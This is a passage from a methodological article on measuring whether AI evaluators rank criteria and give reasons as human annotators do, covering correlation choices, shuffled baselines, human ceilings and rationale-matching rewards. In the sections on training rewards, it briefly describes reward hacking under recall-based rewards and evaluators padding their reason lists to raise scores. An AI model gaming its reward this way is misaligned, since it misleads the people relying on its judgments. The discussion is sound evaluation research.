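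Another method is to pool the pairs. The evaluator has 16 pairs in the human order and 14 in the opposite order, so the pooled value is (16 − 14)/30, again 0.07. The two methods always agree when every list orders the same number of pairs, but they can differ when some rationales are incomplete. Suppose one annotator names only accuracy, which orders four pairs, and the evaluator gets all four right. Another annotator ranks all five criteria, and the evaluator gets five of the ten pairs right. The evaluator scores 1 on the first list and 0 on the second, for a mean of 0.5, while pooling gives (9 − 5)/14 = 0.29. The pooled value reflects how often the evaluator gets a pair right, and it gives more weight to annotators who name more criteria.

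The third method averages the ranks first and then computes one correlation. In the table, the human ranks average 2.00 for A, 2.33 for B, 2.67 for C, 3.33 for D and 4.67 for E. The evaluator gave the same three lists as the humans but for different cases, so its average ranks are identical and tau is 1. Its overall priorities match the human ones, although its agreement with them on individual cases was barely better than chance.

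Agreement on overall priorities may be enough if the evaluator only compares two chatbots over thousands of answers. If a program acts on the evaluator's verdict about one patient's question, agreement in individual cases matters more.

Averaging the ranks first also loses statistical power, because the final correlation compares only five averages, however many cases there are. Gao, Hu and colleagues studied the same choice for 32 automatic metrics that score texts, in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024). No two of the twelve measures they tried ranked the metrics identically on a well-known set of summaries, and the rankings differed more when the measures grouped the scores differently. Averaging first was the worst grouping for telling metrics apart.

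The best method in their tests put the scores from all the inputs into one long list and computed a single correlation. For complete rankings without ties, the resulting rho equals the mean of the separate rhos, because every case has the same average rank and spread. For weights or points, differences between cases can inflate the single correlation, as with the pooled correlations in *Self-Interpretability*.

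### How far a mean strays from zero by chance

If the evaluator orders five criteria at random, tau averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.41. (For n criteria its variance is 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)), as in the normal approximation for one list.) The mean of N independent lists has a standard deviation √N times smaller, which is 0.041 for 100 lists:

| Criteria | 1 list | 25 lists | 100 lists | 400 lists |
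|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

A single list of three criteria can never give a significant result, but many such lists combined can. With 100 lists of five criteria, a mean tau of about 0.08 is already significant at the 0.05 level. But a tau of 0.08 means that the evaluator put only 54% of pairs in the human order, compared with 50% for guessing. A large dataset can therefore give a small p-value even when the agreement is almost useless.

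The calculation also assumes that the evaluator orders the criteria afresh in every case. If it instead picked one order at random and repeated it 100 times, and people repeated one order too, all 100 taus would be the same number and the standard deviation of their mean would still be 0.41. Real evaluators probably fall between these extremes, so researchers should expect a standard deviation of at least 0.041.

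### Averages and confidence intervals

Textbooks often advise converting correlations before averaging them, using Fisher's z-transform:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This works for correlations between long lists of measurements, which are rarely exactly 1. Short rankings often agree perfectly, and r = 1 makes the denominator zero and z infinite. One such list among a hundred makes the average infinite, and one list with r = −1 makes it negative infinity. If a dataset contains both, the average is undefined.

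Some researchers might replace 1 with a number just below it, but the result then depends heavily on the number they choose. For example, if nine lists have a tau of 0.4 and a tenth has a tau of 1, the ordinary mean is 0.46. Replacing 1 with 0.999 before the transform gives 0.64, and replacing it with 0.999999 gives 0.80.

The usual confidence interval based on the transform fails too. The version for tau, given by Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, divides by √(n − 4), where n is the number of criteria. This divisor is zero for four criteria and the square root of a negative number for three. They also point out that a mean of correlations isn't itself a correlation, so it is unclear whether the transform applies to it. The ordinary mean of the taus has none of these problems.

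Bootstrapping, the same resampling with repeats used for Smith's index, gives a confidence interval without a formula. It recomputes the mean tau for a few thousand random draws of cases and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If several annotators explained each case, all their lists must go into the draw together, along with everything the evaluator wrote about that case. Five annotators looking at the same two answers will often mention the same glaring error, so their lists aren't independent evidence. If 100 cases have five annotators each and taus from the same case correlate at 0.5, treating the 500 taus as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. If several cases come from the same question, it's safer to draw whole questions.

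Deutsch and colleagues tested several bootstrap methods on scores for summaries. When they resampled only the texts, their 95% intervals for the mean correlation contained the result from new data only 62% to 73% of the time. Resampling the summarisation systems as well raised this to between 88% and 93%, because the new data came from different systems as well as different texts. In a test of priorities, the criteria take the place of the systems. Since A to E are a fixed list, resampling only the cases is right, but the interval then applies only to those five criteria.

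To compare two evaluators, researchers should bootstrap the difference between them, drawing the same cases for both in each resample. They can also run a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two evaluators' lists in a random half of the cases and checks how often the difference is as large as the real one. Neither method measures how much an evaluator's replies vary between runs, so researchers also need to run each evaluator several times.

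### An evaluator that always gives the same order

Suppose people share a default order, ABCDE, and each human list differs from it by one random swap of neighbours, giving BACDE, ACBDE, ABDCE or ABCED. An evaluator that ignores the cases and always returns ABCDE will still have only one reversed pair in each case, so its mean tau is 0.8. With 100 cases, that is almost 20 standard deviations above zero.

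Researchers can expose this by comparing the evaluator's list for each case with human lists from other cases. The mean of these taus is the *shuffled baseline*. For the evaluator that always returns ABCDE, the baseline is also 0.8, so matching its lists with the right cases does not raise the mean tau.

An evaluator that reproduces the human list in every case has a mean tau of 1. When its list is compared with a human list from another case, the two contain the same swap a quarter of the time, which gives a tau of 1. The rest of the time the swaps differ, so two pairs are reversed and tau is 0.6. The shuffled baseline is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the gain is 0.3.

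Two more evaluators show why a report needs both the mean and the gain:

| Evaluator | Mean tau | Shuffled baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns ABCDE | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Returns ABCDE with a random neighbour swap | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Returns the human list for each case | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Returns the human list for each case, with brevity moved to the front | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

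The last evaluator has by far the lowest mean, but it follows the differences between cases closely. Its one fault is ranking brevity first, which could be easy to correct. The first evaluator has a high mean but doesn't respond to differences between cases. That may be acceptable if people's priorities are almost constant, but a single sensible guess would have given the same result.

A gain of zero can also come from the human data. If the swaps in the human lists are annotators' mistakes, they contain no pattern for an evaluator to match. Researchers with two annotators per case can check this by comparing one annotator's lists with the other's, first for the same case and then for different cases. If the annotators agree no more on the same case than on different cases, the data can't show whether an evaluator adapts its order to the case.

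### The permutation test

The shuffled baseline leads directly to a test of whether the evaluator's lists have anything to do with the particular cases:

1. Compute the mean tau with every evaluator list beside the human list for the same case.
2. Shuffle the human lists among the cases, keeping all the annotations of a case together, and recompute the mean.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 9,999.
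4. Count the shuffles with a mean at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.

For the evaluator that always returns ABCDE, every shuffle gives exactly 0.8, so p = 1. For the one that reproduces 100 human lists, the shuffled means rarely differ from 0.7 by more than 0.05. Almost no shuffle will reach 1, so p is 1/10,000.

Psychologists use the same method to compare personality profiles. In *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018) measured six kinds of interests, such as practical, artistic and social work, in German tenth graders and their parents. The profiles of mothers and daughters had an average correlation of 0.35. When the researchers randomly paired daughters with other girls' mothers 1,000 times, the average was still 0.19, because women's interests tend to be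 alike. The average correlation between mothers and fathers was 0.18, compared with −0.18 for random couples. Correct pairing therefore raised the average correlation by 0.36 for couples but by only 0.16 for mothers and daughters.

The result depends on which lists can be swapped. Etzel and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.02 between mothers and sons, significantly above the −0.15 for random pairs. They then dropped some extreme couples and allowed swaps only between families whose parents were about equally similar to each other. Dropping those couples changed the real average to −0.04, which fell within the range for random pairs.

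Restricting the shuffle also matters when testing evaluators. In a dataset of medical questions and essays, people will probably rank accuracy first for the medical questions and rank clarity higher for the essays. An evaluator whose rankings reflect only this difference will beat a baseline that shuffles across the whole dataset. Shuffling medical cases only with other medical cases tests whether the evaluator also responds to the individual question.

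Another remedy is to subtract the average profile from each person's profile before correlating the profiles, as *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* does. If an evaluator always ranks the criteria in the same order, this leaves only zeros, so the correlation can't be computed. Shuffling is simpler for ranks because it works with tau.

When there is no common default, shuffling should reduce agreement to chance. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a control that paired rationales with random claims. With eight possible hidden states, accuracy fell to between 8% and 17%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Researchers who rank criteria can't assume their baseline will be this low.

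Measures of shared reasons need a baseline for the same purpose. In *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support, people and AI evaluators matched on whether they mentioned a theme 68% of the time. But if each side mentioned a theme in 20% of its rationales, independently of the other, they would match in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases by chance. The real themes may be more or less common than that, so a shuffled comparison is needed to show how much of the 68% reflects the particular conversation.

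### The human ceiling

An evaluator can't be expected to agree with people much better than people agree with one another. The *human ceiling* is the agreement between annotators, measured the same way as agreement between the evaluator and people. If two annotators have a mean tau of 0.5 on the same cases, an evaluator with a mean tau of 0.5 against individual annotators agrees with them as well as another person would.

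Researchers often compare the evaluator with a consensus of several annotators instead, which favours the evaluator. If each annotator starts from the default order ABCDE and mistakenly swaps one random pair of neighbours, independently of the others, then two annotators have a mean tau of 0.7. With enough annotators, the mistakes cancel out and their average ranks give ABCDE. An evaluator that always returns ABCDE has a tau of 1 with this consensus, so it appears to do better than the annotators, whose mean tau with each other is 0.7.

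But a single annotator would also do better against the consensus, with a tau of 0.8. A fair comparison measures the evaluator and the annotator against the same reference. The evaluator scores 1 to the annotator's 0.8 against the consensus, and 0.8 to 0.7 against a single annotator. It scores higher in both cases because it makes no accidental errors. "Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since a very consistent evaluator can exceed it without understanding anything that people don't.

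In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) compared how sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated recommendations for ten business scenarios on four qualities. The mean rho across all 120 pairs of managers was 0.158, while the model's rho with the managers' average ratings was 0.715. The researchers concluded that the model agrees with the group more consistently than one expert agrees with another.

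The two figures aren't comparable, and the size of the distortion can be estimated. If every pair of raters correlates at r, one rater's correlation with the average of k others is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is about 0.34. By the same reasoning, the model's correlation with a single manager was about 0.33. So the model leads by roughly 0.715 to 0.34, or 0.33 to 0.16, which is still clear but much smaller than 0.715 to 0.158 suggests. The formula is only approximate for rho. The comparison also rests on 40 ratings per person, and the managers' average score was 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for their rankings to agree.

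In other studies, a fair comparison reverses the result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a benchmark in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The evaluator, Mistral Large, reached 0.28 against the students' median rating, while the students reached 0.23 with one another. But when each student was compared with the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40, above the evaluator's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

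He and colleagues also found that focusing on disputed cases can give the evaluator an advantage. On code summaries that three people had all scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement between people was close to zero. When the researchers put a human rater in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, the human rater had a similar lead. Raters will agree poorly on cases selected because they disagreed, so anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection will look better. With six or more raters, one half can identify the disputed cases and the other half can provide the comparison.

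A leave-one-out test is a fair design even with few annotators. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, three experts and an AI evaluator scored 50 answers. The researchers set aside each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or the evaluator came closer to the mean of the other two. The evaluator passed all three trials. The method comes from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and is easy to adapt to criteria. Researchers can combine the remaining annotators' ranks into one order, then compute tau between that order and the ranks of both the evaluator and the annotator left out. This is a good test of whether the evaluator could stand in for an annotator, but a consistent evaluator has an advantage here too.

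*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tests evaluators in two steps. The first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three annotators, which 36 of 54 evaluators reached. The second avoids the consensus by comparing each evaluator with the annotators one at a time, and 27 passed. Four of those agreed with people unusually well, which Han and colleagues say could reflect either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments. For lists of criteria, the shuffled baseline could help to separate these explanations, because an evaluator that oversimplifies by repeating one order shows no gain over that baseline.

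The baseline and the ceiling can also be combined into one score by dividing the evaluator's gain over its shuffled baseline by the gain between annotators. A score of 0 means the evaluator doesn't respond to the case, and 1 means it responds as much as another person does. For ratings, He and colleagues propose a similar score, with 0 set by a random scorer that uses each rating as often as people do but ignores the text. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on rating how well messages explained a code change. On readability, where people barely beat the random scorer, one system scored 1.13, and the researchers warn that a value above 1 need not mean better judgment. When people gain little, the division turns small errors into large ones, so it's better to report the two gains separately.

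### Right and wrong verdicts

If the evaluator chose the gold answer, its order of criteria can show whether it was right for the same reasons as people. If it chose the other answer, low agreement is unsurprising because its list and the human rationale explain opposite choices, especially when the evaluator stated its order after its verdict. An average over both kinds of case therefore partly measures accuracy, which researchers already know.

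The average can even point the wrong way:

| | Mean tau, right verdicts | Mean tau, wrong verdicts | Share of verdicts right | Overall mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.64 |

Evaluator 1 is closer to the human order in both groups, but has a lower overall mean because it gets more verdicts wrong.

The wrong verdicts are worth studying separately. If an evaluator picks the short, false answer about ibuprofen and gives the order ABCDE, its priorities appear to match the human ones, so it may have failed to detect that the answer is false. If it gives DEABC instead, it may have detected the falsehood but given more weight to clarity. As with edited answers, asking the evaluator which answer is more accurate would help distinguish these cases. If right and wrong verdicts were scored together, the first kind of error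 would raise the evaluator's score and could be mistaken for success.

Reporting only the right verdicts also has a drawback, because each evaluator is then tested on a different set of cases. A weak evaluator may be right only on easy cases, where one answer is plainly false and everyone names accuracy first. To compare two evaluators, researchers should use the cases that both got right. They should also recompute the shuffled baseline and the human ceiling on those cases, since easy cases can raise both of these as well as the evaluators' scores. *HEART*'s 68% covers only comparisons in which people and evaluators preferred the same response, and they disagreed on roughly a fifth.

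### What to report

A reader can judge a claim that an evaluator ranks criteria as people do if the paper gives at least:

- the number of cases, criteria and annotators per case, and how many cases it left out because the rationale gave no order
- whether the evaluator's order is stated or revealed
- the coefficient, its treatment of ties, and whether the researchers averaged the coefficients, pooled the pairs or averaged the ranks
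- the result with a bootstrap interval, and what they resampled
- the shuffled baseline, which cases could change places, and the p-value of the permutation test
- the evaluator's most common order and how often it gave it
- the agreement between annotators on the same cases, with people and evaluator both compared with single annotators or both with a consensus
- all of these results separately for right and wrong verdicts, with the number of cases in each group

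He and colleagues also ask researchers to publish each annotator's ratings, not just the combined ones. Readers can then compute a missing baseline or ceiling without collecting new data.

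## Scoring shared reasons instead of order

Most human rationales give reasons without ranking them, so recent studies have largely ignored order and measured how many of the human reasons the evaluator also finds. These reasons are usually specific points about the two answers, so comparing them can reveal differences that a ranking of broad criteria would hide. For example, an annotator and an evaluator can both put accuracy first but object to different statements.

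### Matching reasons one by one

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues, many of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed a score called Rationale Consistency. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare answers and explain their choices. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' comments into *atomic reasons*, each making one specific point, and to remove duplicates and vague remarks. They kept only pairs with three to seven reasons (4.37 on average) and called the resulting dataset HelpSteer3-Atomic.

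The evaluator lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and rates how fully the evaluator covered each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can belong to only one match, so a single broad remark can't count several times. The score for a case is

(total rating of the best set of matches) / (number of human reasons)

This is a form of *recall*, the share of the human reasons that the evaluator found. Rationale Consistency is the average over all cases.

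In one case, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips that included the idea of playing a game in advance and kept to a "count limit" of 100. People preferred the second of two sets and gave four reasons. They faulted the first set for never naming the product, using hashtags and exceeding 100 characters, and the second for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set. o3 found three of the four reasons and scored 0.75. o3-mini praised the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that promised ads under 100 characters, and scored 0.

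The zero is a little harsh on length, because the user never said whether the limit was in characters or words. All the ads in the first set come to about 65 words, so they would comply if it was in words. But o3-mini also missed that the product name was absent, which is hard to excuse in an advertisement.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 chose the human-preferred answer about equally often, o3-mini's average score was almost 50% lower than o3's.

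Wang and colleagues checked the measurement in three ways. They read 93 of GPT-5's lists and found them faithful to the comments. They replaced the matching model, Qwen-Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, and the evaluators' scores barely changed (R² = 0.983). They also built a second benchmark, CW-Atomic, from 207 pairs of creative texts with different annotators, and the models ranked similarly on it (rho = 0.85).

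These checks are good evidence that the ranking of models is stable. They are weaker evidence that the matches are right, because two matching models can make the same mistakes and the researchers report no comparison with human matching. They also don't show that 0.4 is low, because the paper doesn't report how well a human expert would score. The HelpSteer3 lists pool comments from several annotators, so one more expert would probably miss many of the reasons too. Leaving out one annotator at a time and scoring them against the rest could show how many.

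### What recall leaves out

The evaluator has to rank its five reasons by importance, but their order doesn't affect its score. Suppose the human reasons in the ibuprofen case are that the short answer is wrong about safety, that it doesn't mention the pharmacist, and that the long answer is clumsy. An evaluator that names all three scores 1, even if it puts clumsiness first and safety last. If it names only one, it scores 1/3, no matter which one it names.

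When a case has three human reasons, the evaluator can also add two false ones without lowering its score. When a case has seven, it can't score above 5/7, or 0.71, because only five of its reasons count. This cap can't explain the low scores, though, because cases average 4.37 human reasons, which makes the highest possible average score at least 0.90.

The lists are also an imperfect record of why people chose an answer. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems, so it dropped every strength the annotators praised. Some of the remaining problems are faults in the winning answer, such as its omission of the idea of playing in advance. o3 earned a third of its credit for noticing a fault that counted against its own verdict. The score therefore measures whether the evaluator notices the problems people noticed, which is close to, but not the same as, whether it shares their reasons.

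### Rewarding evaluators for shared reasons

Wang and colleagues also used human reasons to train evaluators. Their reward was *average precision*, the search-engine score from which AP correlation takes its name:

average precision = (sum of P(k) over every place k with a matched reason) / (number of human reasons)

P(k) is the share of the evaluator's first k reasons that match a human one. With four human reasons, the results look like this:

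| Places of the matched reasons | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, for instance, the sum is 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 = 1.43, and dividing by four gives 0.36. This reward encourages the evaluator to put matched reasons before unmatched ones. The researchers say it encourages the evaluator to put the core human reasons first, but the human list has no order, so the reward can't separate core reasons from trivial ones. The evaluator in the last row scores 1 whichever of the four reasons it puts first. Rewarding the right order would require humans to rank their reasons and a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks.

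Unmatched reasons at the end of the list didn't lower the score, and the five-reason limit didn't apply during training. An evaluator could therefore add guesses after its best reasons and possibly raise its score, with no risk of lowering it.

The full reward was average precision for a correct verdict and zero for a wrong one. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the evaluator gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. These are the Rationale Consistency scores:

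| Training | HelpSteer3-Atomic | CW-Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone made the evaluator's reasons less like people's on both benchmarks. Adding reasons to the reward more than reversed the loss on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but left the evaluator only 0.014 above its starting score on creative writing. Much of the HelpSteer3 gain may therefore come from learning which kinds of points its lists contain. One-sided praise, for example, made up 62% of reasons after training on verdicts alone and 0.05% after training on both. Some of that drop may reflect better reasoning, but the lists contain only faults, which gives the evaluator little incentive to praise anything.

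Training on reasons also improved verdicts, with the larger evaluator averaging 84.6% on two outside benchmarks, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. Each version then supervised the training of another model. The model supervised by the evaluator trained on reasons was better at creative writing, scoring 69.1% against 62.0% on Arena-Hard's creative prompts. On hard general prompts, the scores were closer, at 21.2% and 19.1%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

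An alternative reward penalises padding. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the evaluator's reasons that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an evaluator lists five reasons, including three of the four that humans gave, its recall is 0.75, its precision 0.6 and its F1 0.67. If it extends the list to ten and includes the fourth, its recall rises to 1 but its F1 falls to 0.57.

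Recall did slightly better in their test on 49 critiques that people had labelled right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 46 correctly using recall against all the human comments, 45 using F1 against the core ones, and 36 when asked directly whether each critique was right. The researchers still chose F1 for training because recall tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Recall's advantage of one critique is too small to outweigh that problem.

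### Right verdicts with mismatched reasons

Lai and colleagues use a yes-or-no test instead of a count. Gemini 3 Pro picks out the decisive points in a reference rationale and checks whether the evaluator's explanation names them. *Spurious correctness* is then

(correct verdicts with mismatched reasons) / (all correct verdicts)

This test gives some weight to importance because minor points don't count, but it doesn't compare orders. Mismatch rates depend heavily on the reference and the matching rule. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues report mismatched reasons in 12.4% of correct verdicts, while Wang, Wang and colleagues report 26.1%.

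Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have nearly equal accuracy, but their mismatch rates on HelpSteer3 are 40.0% and 59.0%. Because the model trained with RRM-32B was the one that collapsed, Lai and colleagues conclude that high mismatch rates "directly drive policy degeneration" (the policy is the model being trained).

Their other experiments allow a better test of this claim. They trained evaluators of two sizes, either with a reward for correct verdicts or with R-Align, which gives a reward only if the verdict is correct and the reasons match the reference. Each evaluator then supervised the training of the same model, which had started with an average of 53.9 on eight benchmarks:

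| Evaluator | Correct verdicts | Mismatched reasons | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts raised its mismatch rate by 6.9 points, but the model it supervised scored slightly higher, at 59.4 compared with 59.1. The models trained with each of the six evaluators all scored well above 53.9, even though three of the evaluators had mismatch rates of about 45% or more. A high mismatch rate therefore doesn't reliably make training fail.

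Lai and colleagues also report that the trained models' average scores correlated at 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 cases in which the evaluator got both the verdict and the reasons right, but at only 0.366 with verdict accuracy. That contrast depends largely on RRM-32B. Across the six evaluators in the table, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, and six points are too few to distinguish them. The gap also narrows on the other two benchmarks, although the measure that includes reasons still has the higher correlation. Both published correlations are consistent with an average score of about 54.8 for the model trained with RRM-32B. That is far below the other six but just above the starting score, so the calculation may have used a checkpoint from before the worst of the decline.

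The strongest evidence for the claim is the comparison between the two trained 8B evaluators. They had the same starting model, data and settings, and their verdict accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. R-Align cut mismatched reasons by ten points, and the supervised model's average rose from 57.6 to 59.7. Rewarding matched reasons probably helped, but Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had supplied the references, and evaluators may have learned other things from them. The gain was also uneven, with the score rising by 4.9 points on WildBench, a test of general requests, and falling by 3.4 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Repeated runs with several evaluators of equal accuracy and different mismatch rates would be stronger evidence than the collapse of one model.

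### One model in three roles

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales for this benchmark, judged whether other rationales matched them, and took the test itself. It had the lowest mismatch rate on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the references | Gemini 3 Pro | Next lowest (GPT-5 with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Human comments, merged by Gemini | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemini, given the correct label | 1.7% | 3.4% |
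| PPE-Preference | Gemini, given the correct label | 1.6% | 6.9% |

The last two datasets had no human reasons to match. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation of its verdict was instead compared with the explanation it gave for the same verdict when shown the label, and two explanations from the same model can easily match. On PPE-Preference, it chose the human-preferred answer 62.7% of the time, less often than any other proprietary model tested, but when it did choose that answer, its explanation was almost never scored as a mismatch.

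Lai and colleagues checked the matching step against human judgment. Annotators looked at 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had given the correct verdict, and decided whether its rationale agreed with the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 of 0.904 against theirs. This is reassuring evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can match another model's rationales to the reference, but the figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that approved every rationale would have an F1 of 0.75 if 60% of them really matched.

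The validation doesn't address the circularity, because the annotators took the references as given and never saw Gemini's rationales. Lai and colleagues argue that strong models from other companies also have low mismatch rates, so the reasons must be fairly objective. Those low rates do show that models other than Gemini can do well. But Wedgwood and colleagues found that evaluators agree with one another more than with people, so strong models could agree on which reasons are decisive even if annotators would choose different ones.

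The comparison between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B is safer because neither model grades itself. To test Gemini 3 Pro fairly, people could match its rationales and GPT-5's to the original HelpSteer3 comments without knowing which model wrote them. Rationale Consistency has a milder version of the problem, because GPT-5 wrote the atomic lists and was also among the best-scoring models, but a model from another company did the matching.

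### Judging reasons without a reference

Comparing a rationale with a human reference can penalize a valid reason that no annotator thought of, or reward a rationale that resembles the reference but relies on a false claim. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores rationales without a reference. Its method, DeCert, uses language models to check whether a rationale's claims are true of the two answers, cover the important differences between them, and are enough to support the verdict.

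The last check depends on how much each criterion counts. For code, DeCert gives correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If a rationale establishes only that the first answer is more correct, the second could be better on the other three criteria, so the balance could be as low as 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the verdict isn't secure. If the rationale also establishes that the first answer follows instructions better, the worst case is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the verdict holds regardless of completeness and clarity. The check therefore still assumes an order of criteria, which comes from scoring guides that a language model generated. People who valued clarity more would accept different rationales.

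DeCert's training used no human reasons, yet it raised average precision on HelpSteer3-Atomic from 0.206 to 0.262. Checking reasons against the evidence evidently makes them somewhat more like people's. Sun, Bai and colleagues also retested the 8B evaluator trained with R-Align, which scored 72.8% and 48.6% on two verdict benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B they had trained on verdicts alone, with different data, scored 73.5% and 48.3%. They found no sign that matching references improves verdicts, but they didn't measure the R-Align evaluator's reasons.

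None of these rewards makes stated reasons faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the text can't distinguish real reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards.

### Choosing reasons from the same list

Matching free text is unnecessary if people and evaluators choose from the same list of reasons. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where users submit a dataset and a question, compare two AI-written analyses without knowing which models produced them, and vote. They can then tick any of seven reasons: more accurate, more complete, better report, better charts, better code, faster, or other.

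The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, and 1,751 of them included reasons. Users cited completeness in 60.9% of these votes, accuracy in 48.5%, charts in 31.8%, the report in 23.8%, code in 18.2% and speed in 11.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro then judged 500 of the pairs in the same format. They chose the same analysis as the user 66% to 67% of the time.

The paper doesn't report how often users and evaluators ticked the same reasons, although its data would allow it. Any such figure should account for chance. An evaluator that ticked each reason as often as people do, but without regard to the case, would still recover about 42% of the human ticks, excluding "other". Chance matches should be much rarer with the specific reasons in HelpSteer3-Atomic, so a recall of 0.4 would indicate very different levels of agreement on the two tests. A shared tick is also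 weaker evidence of agreement than a shared atomic reason, because a user and an evaluator can both tick "more accurate" because of different errors.

The format also doesn't let users order the reasons they tick, so researchers can rank reasons only by how often people choose them. And because the reasons describe only the winner, users can't record that the losing analysis had better charts.

Sun, Huang and colleagues compared choices instead. Users picked the analysis with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the evaluators did so 56.7% of the time. In 37 pairs, the three evaluators agreed that one analysis was more correct and the other had better figures. Each evaluator chose the one they had judged more correct in 25 or 29 of these pairs, while users chose it in only 15. This could mean that users rank charts above correctness, although they ticked accuracy far more often than charts.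 It could also mean that they missed the errors or disagreed with the evaluators about which analysis was more correct. As with edited answers, researchers would have to ask users which analysis was more accurate before drawing conclusions about priorities.

It isn't clear, even among people, how closely shared reasons go with shared verdicts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators picked one of five reasons, such as "more helpful" or "more concise". The association between reasons and agreement on the verdict fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The test has four degrees of freedom, which suggests that it measured whether agreement was more common with some reasons than with others, not whether people who agree tend to give the same reason.

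### When to measure overlap, order or both

Overlap is a better measure than rank order when someone will act on the individual reasons. If a program rewrites answers to fix the faults an evaluator lists, the evaluator has to find the faults that matter, and their order is secondary as long as the program fixes them all. Precision should be measured along with recall, because each fault the evaluator reports wrongly leads to a needless or harmful edit.

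Order matters more when criteria conflict. An evaluator may identify that the long ibuprofen answer is accurate but clumsy and that the short one is clear but wrong. It can give all the annotators' reasons and still choose the short answer. Its recall would be perfect, and only its order of criteria or its verdict would reveal the problem.

An evaluator that supervises training has to find the faults in unfamiliar answers and then weigh them. It can score well on recall and badly on tau, or the reverse. Suppose annotators rank five reasons. One evaluator finds all five but reverses their order, so its recall is 1 and its tau is −1. Another finds only the top two, in the right order, so its recall is 0.4 and its tau is 1. Averaging the two numbers would hide what each evaluator does wrong, so it's better to report them separately.

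A simple compromise is to weight recall by importance. If annotators give 6 points to the false statement about safety, 3 to the missing pharmacist and 1 to the clumsy writing, an evaluator that finds only the clumsy writing scores 0.1, while one that finds only the false statement scores 0.6. This uses the human priorities without requiring the evaluator to rank anything.

To measure order directly, researchers can match the reasons first and then calculate tau on the matched ones, if annotators ranked theirs. At present this gives very little data per case, because even the best model on HelpSteer3-Atomic recovers the equivalent of fewer than two human reasons per case. Two matched reasons give only one pair to compare, and a single reason gives none, so researchers would have to pool pairs from many cases.

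## Why a human rationale is not an answer key

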